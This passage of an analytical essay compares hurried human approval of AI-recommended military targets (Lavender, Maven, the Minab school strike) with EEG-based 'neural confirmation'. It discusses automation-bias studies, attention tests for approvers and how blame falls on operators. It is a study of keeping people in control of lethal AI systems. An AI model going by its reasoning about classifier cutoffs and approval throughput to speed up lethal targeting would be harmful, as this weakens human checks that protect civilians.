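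The Israeli army rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It said its rules require analysts to "conduct independent examinations" of each target, according to the AI Incident Database. But officers may not have followed those rules.

Later work casts doubt on the 20-second figure. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a December 2024 Washington Post investigation and conclude that the reports of decisions in seconds were "likely incorrect". They think Lavender's use reflected how much uncertainty commanders were willing to accept. But commanders could have accepted weak evidence while their analysts also rushed. The 20-second figure is best treated as one officer's description of their own work, which may not be typical.

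### Thousands of targets in Iran

The United States used the Maven Smart System to help choose targets in its war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck by US forces in 38 days (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

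The time available to check each target depends on how many people share the work. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but people checking different targets at the same time could each take longer than that. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people using Maven in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000. If 2,000 people each worked 12 hours on 1,000 targets, every target would get 24 hours of work, compared with about 14 minutes if 20 people did it. The reports on Iran don't give the number of reviewers.

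Many of the targets were also years old. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that, for buildings chosen in advance, military lawyers examine the target list and reviewers look again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Even so, former officials told O'Connor that people may be unable to keep up with the software. In September 2026, witnesses warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

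American missiles hit a primary school in Minab on the first day of the war. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths. Albergotti reported in March that people, not AI, were to blame. The school was on the site of a Revolutionary Guard compound that was probably on an old target list. Analysts had missed new walls and a separate entrance in later satellite images.

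The Pentagon had released no findings by July, the Associated Press (2026) reported. In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review blamed outdated imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes the investigation. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. According to The Decoder, an analyst had noted that the site was a school, but the note never reached the targeting database.

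These accounts are compatible if the software repeated an old mistake and the reviewers had no information that exposed it. In that case, a second source would have helped, since even Iranian business listings mentioned the school, but more time with the same outdated information would have helped little. Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

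### How easily people defer to a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. People may follow a wrong recommendation, or fail to act because the system raised no alert. They can also trust a system too little. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes did this in 1988 when they rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner and shot it down.

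Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol, for 0.65 seconds apiece. One picture then came back without its symbol, and participants had to say whether that symbol had meant enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

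Although the robot had told people that it could make mistakes, they changed their answer 58% of the time in the laboratory and 67% online when it disagreed with them. Accuracy fell from 72% on their first answers to 54% after the robot disagreed in the laboratory, and from 65% to 41% online.

Participants had nothing to check, because the symbol had disappeared. Those who changed their answers had also been less sure of them initially. Holbrook and colleagues point out that the task does not resemble real military procedures, and they did not recruit soldiers.

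People deferred much less in an experiment that let them check. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education. The civilians came from an earlier study of 9,000 adults, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. They then received advice, labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

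In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to work out the answer, cadets switched to follow wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%, but those percentages seem to include rounds in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians when they count only rounds with wrong advice and adjust for differences such as skill at the task. They suggest military training may explain the gap but acknowledge they can't prove it.

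The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time. That figure is probably misleading, because it seems to count cadets who were right at first and kept their answer as having rejected the advice. Each cadet did five easier rounds, and about four in nine of those came with AI advice, which makes roughly 524 rounds with advice. The analysis covers 516, so it can't have left out the rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer.

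Soldiers may be more sceptical about moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical decisions, no participant who received a robot's advice mentioned following it blindly. But people don't always notice or admit that a machine has influenced them.

Hurried approvers are therefore more likely to agree when they are unsure and have nothing else to go on, though they won't necessarily agree with everything. Better software could make this worse. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more of these errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

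### The two practices side by side

| | Neural confirmation | Hurried approval |
|---|---|---|
| Time on each target | About a tenth of a second per showing | About 20 seconds in one officer's account, and often unknown |
| Information seen | One picture | The picture, the file and the software's recommendation, if the approver reads them |
| Power to refuse | The operator can look away but can't withhold a response | The approver can say no, wait or ask a question |
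| Independence from the software | The operator need not see its score | The recommendation is usually on the screen |
| If attention lapses | Usually no brain response, so no attack | Possibly a click anyway, so the attack goes ahead |
| Record left behind | An EEG score and responses to any test pictures | A name, a time and perhaps the reasons |
| Who sets the threshold | Whoever sets the classifier's cutoff | The commander's rules and the approver's own doubts |

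Even a rushed approver who takes 20 seconds has 200 times as long as a picture stays on screen in a rapid stream. A neural system could use those 20 seconds to show the picture three times among others and average the responses. If noise in the EEG were the only source of error, this would raise an AUROC of 0.82 to about 0.94. But if a hoe looks like a rifle at a glance, it may well look like one all three times, and averaging would then give the wrong classification a higher confidence score.

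The approver can also check information that isn't in the picture. An operator searching for military compounds would probably have produced a P300 in response to an aerial picture of the compound in Minab. A hurried approver might also have approved it, but could have looked up the address first.

### Testing whether anyone is paying attention

Surprisingly, neural confirmation can be more independent of the software than a hurried human approval. Designers can mix the software's choice into a stream of pictures already known to contain or lack targets, without telling the operator which picture the software picked or how confident it was. In Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, people did better before they got the robot's input. A brain response recorded within a second of the picture is like their first answer, and the operator can't revise it to match the software.

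This independence is limited, because the software still chooses which candidates the operator sees. A good decoy might fool both.

The known pictures can also show whether the operator is paying attention. Suppose the system detects a response to 80% of known targets when the operator is attentive and 10% when they are daydreaming. Known targets appear every seven seconds, far enough apart that each should evoke a full P300. After ten targets, or 70 seconds, the system should have detected about eight responses from an attentive operator, or about one from a daydreaming operator. If it requires at least five to count an operator as attentive, it will misjudge either kind of operator less than 1% of the time, provided the responses are independent. The system could then ignore any confirmation it recorded while the operator wasn't paying attention.

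A click on "approve" can't show whether the person looked at the target. Someone can approve 50 targets in a row without looking at any of them, and the record will look the same as if they had studied each one.

Neural confirmation might stop more wrongful attacks than a human approver who clicks "yes" every time. Suppose the software flags 100 people for confirmation as targets, and ten of them are unarmed. That approver would confirm all ten. The EEG classifier in the Army Research Laboratory's experiment marked 39% of unarmed people as targets, so it would confirm about four. A human approver would have to catch more than six of the ten mistakes to do better.

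That comparison favors EEG, because unarmed people whom the software has already misidentified as armed may look more like armed people than the unarmed people in the experiment did. The classifier would also block some attacks on armed people, and an army could lower the classifier's cutoff until it blocked almost no attacks. No published experiment appears to have directly compared neural confirmation with hurried approval.

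### The approver who could have asked

The best argument for the hurried approver is that they can stop to ask for a newer satellite picture, phone the analyst who wrote the file, or refuse to approve a target until someone explains it. Even if approvers rarely do so, a commander can tell them to start doing these things, for example after a strike has hit a school. Telling an operator to be more careful can't add these checks to a preconscious brain response.

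People can also blame an approver for not checking further. An officer who spent 20 seconds checking that a target was a man could perhaps have spent five minutes checking whether he was a fighter. An officer who expects to be held responsible for that choice has a reason to take the five minutes. An operator doesn't make such a choice when their brain responds to a picture.

But an approver who is allowed to stop may be unable to in practice. If someone has 500 targets to approve in a 12-hour shift, they have 86 seconds for each, and spending ten minutes on one uses up the time for seven. They can realistically stop only if their commander lets the queue grow. Kahn and colleagues also note that procedures may require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. In that case the fault lies mainly with whoever wrote the procedures.

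An operator could also pass every attention test by noticing rifles or launchers, yet have no chance to find out that a building is a school.

### The same check without an EEG cap

Airports already test attention without recording brain signals. Their X-ray machines occasionally insert an image of a bomb, gun or knife into the picture of a passenger's bag and record whether the security screener reports it. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who did better on them were also more likely to catch testers who tried to smuggle real prohibited items through.

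An army could test target approvals the same way, by putting fake files in an approver's queue. Approving one would not launch anything. Some of the fake files should contain mistakes, such as a farmer with a hoe marked as a target, or a compound whose latest picture is ten years old. Others should be sound, or an approver could pass by refusing everything. These tests could cover more than EEG can, such as whether the approver asks for a new picture of the compound, which is the right response.

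It would take a while to measure one person's performance. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 tests give a reliability of 0.7, where 1 would mean that differences between people's scores contained no random error. Psychologists recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a result has consequences for the person tested. If a set of tests has reliability r, a set k times as long has reliability

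kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

so reaching 0.8 would take about 171 tests, and 0.9 about 386. The airport aimed to put a fake item in 2.9% of bags. At that rate, and 20 seconds a target, an approver would need about 19 hours to complete 100 tests. That is quick enough to identify a careless approver within a week, but too slow to catch someone whose mind wanders for ten minutes.

A rapid stream of pictures could reveal the lapse within about a minute because it includes known targets, and a button could probably provide the same check as EEG. Key presses are hard to match to pictures shown at ten a second, but when known targets come seven seconds apart, it is obvious which target the viewer was reacting to.

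Fake files also have to be convincing. In a study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners found about a third of the fake images unrealistic. An approver who learns to recognize the fakes will pass the tests without being careful about anything else. An approver who wrongly suspects a real target is a fake might also approve it casually, thinking nothing will happen.

Hiding the software's score would make approvers more independent, but only if their first answer is kept. Participants in Holbrook and colleagues' experiments gave their own answer before they learned the robot's, and most changed it when the two differed. An army could keep the first answer and send any disagreement with the software to a second reviewer.

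There is some evidence against hiding the score. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people made less effort when the AI was confident, but also gave its predictions too little weight. The best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and showed people its predictions for the rest. That policy may suit fact-checking, but in targeting it would let through every mistake the software was confident about. It might be better to show approvers the prediction after they have recorded an answer and their reasons.

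### Somewhere to put the blame

Both practices could leave a person blamed for something they barely controlled. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of how much was left. The operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full, and shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made mistakes, but the designers had given them misleading information, and managers had ignored problems with clogged filters.

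A hurried approver can be in the same position. After the Minab strike, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes. Even if he is right, that person may have seen only an old picture and a recommendation from Maven. Blaming only the approver, or only the AI, would excuse whoever failed to pass on the analyst's note and whoever cut the staff.

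Neural confirmation would make an even better crumple zone, because the operator would have less control and the evidence against them would look more scientific. An army could produce a recording of the operator's brain "confirming" the target, along with test results showing that they had been paying attention, and this might wrongly persuade a court or the public that the operator had chosen the attack.

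Investigators could guard against this by finding out what the person saw, how long they had, and what happened to colleagues who refused targets. An approver who gave a careless "yes" deserves much of the blame if they had the file, an hour and a commander who welcomed questions. If they had 20 seconds and a quota, some of that blame should shift to the officer who set the quota.
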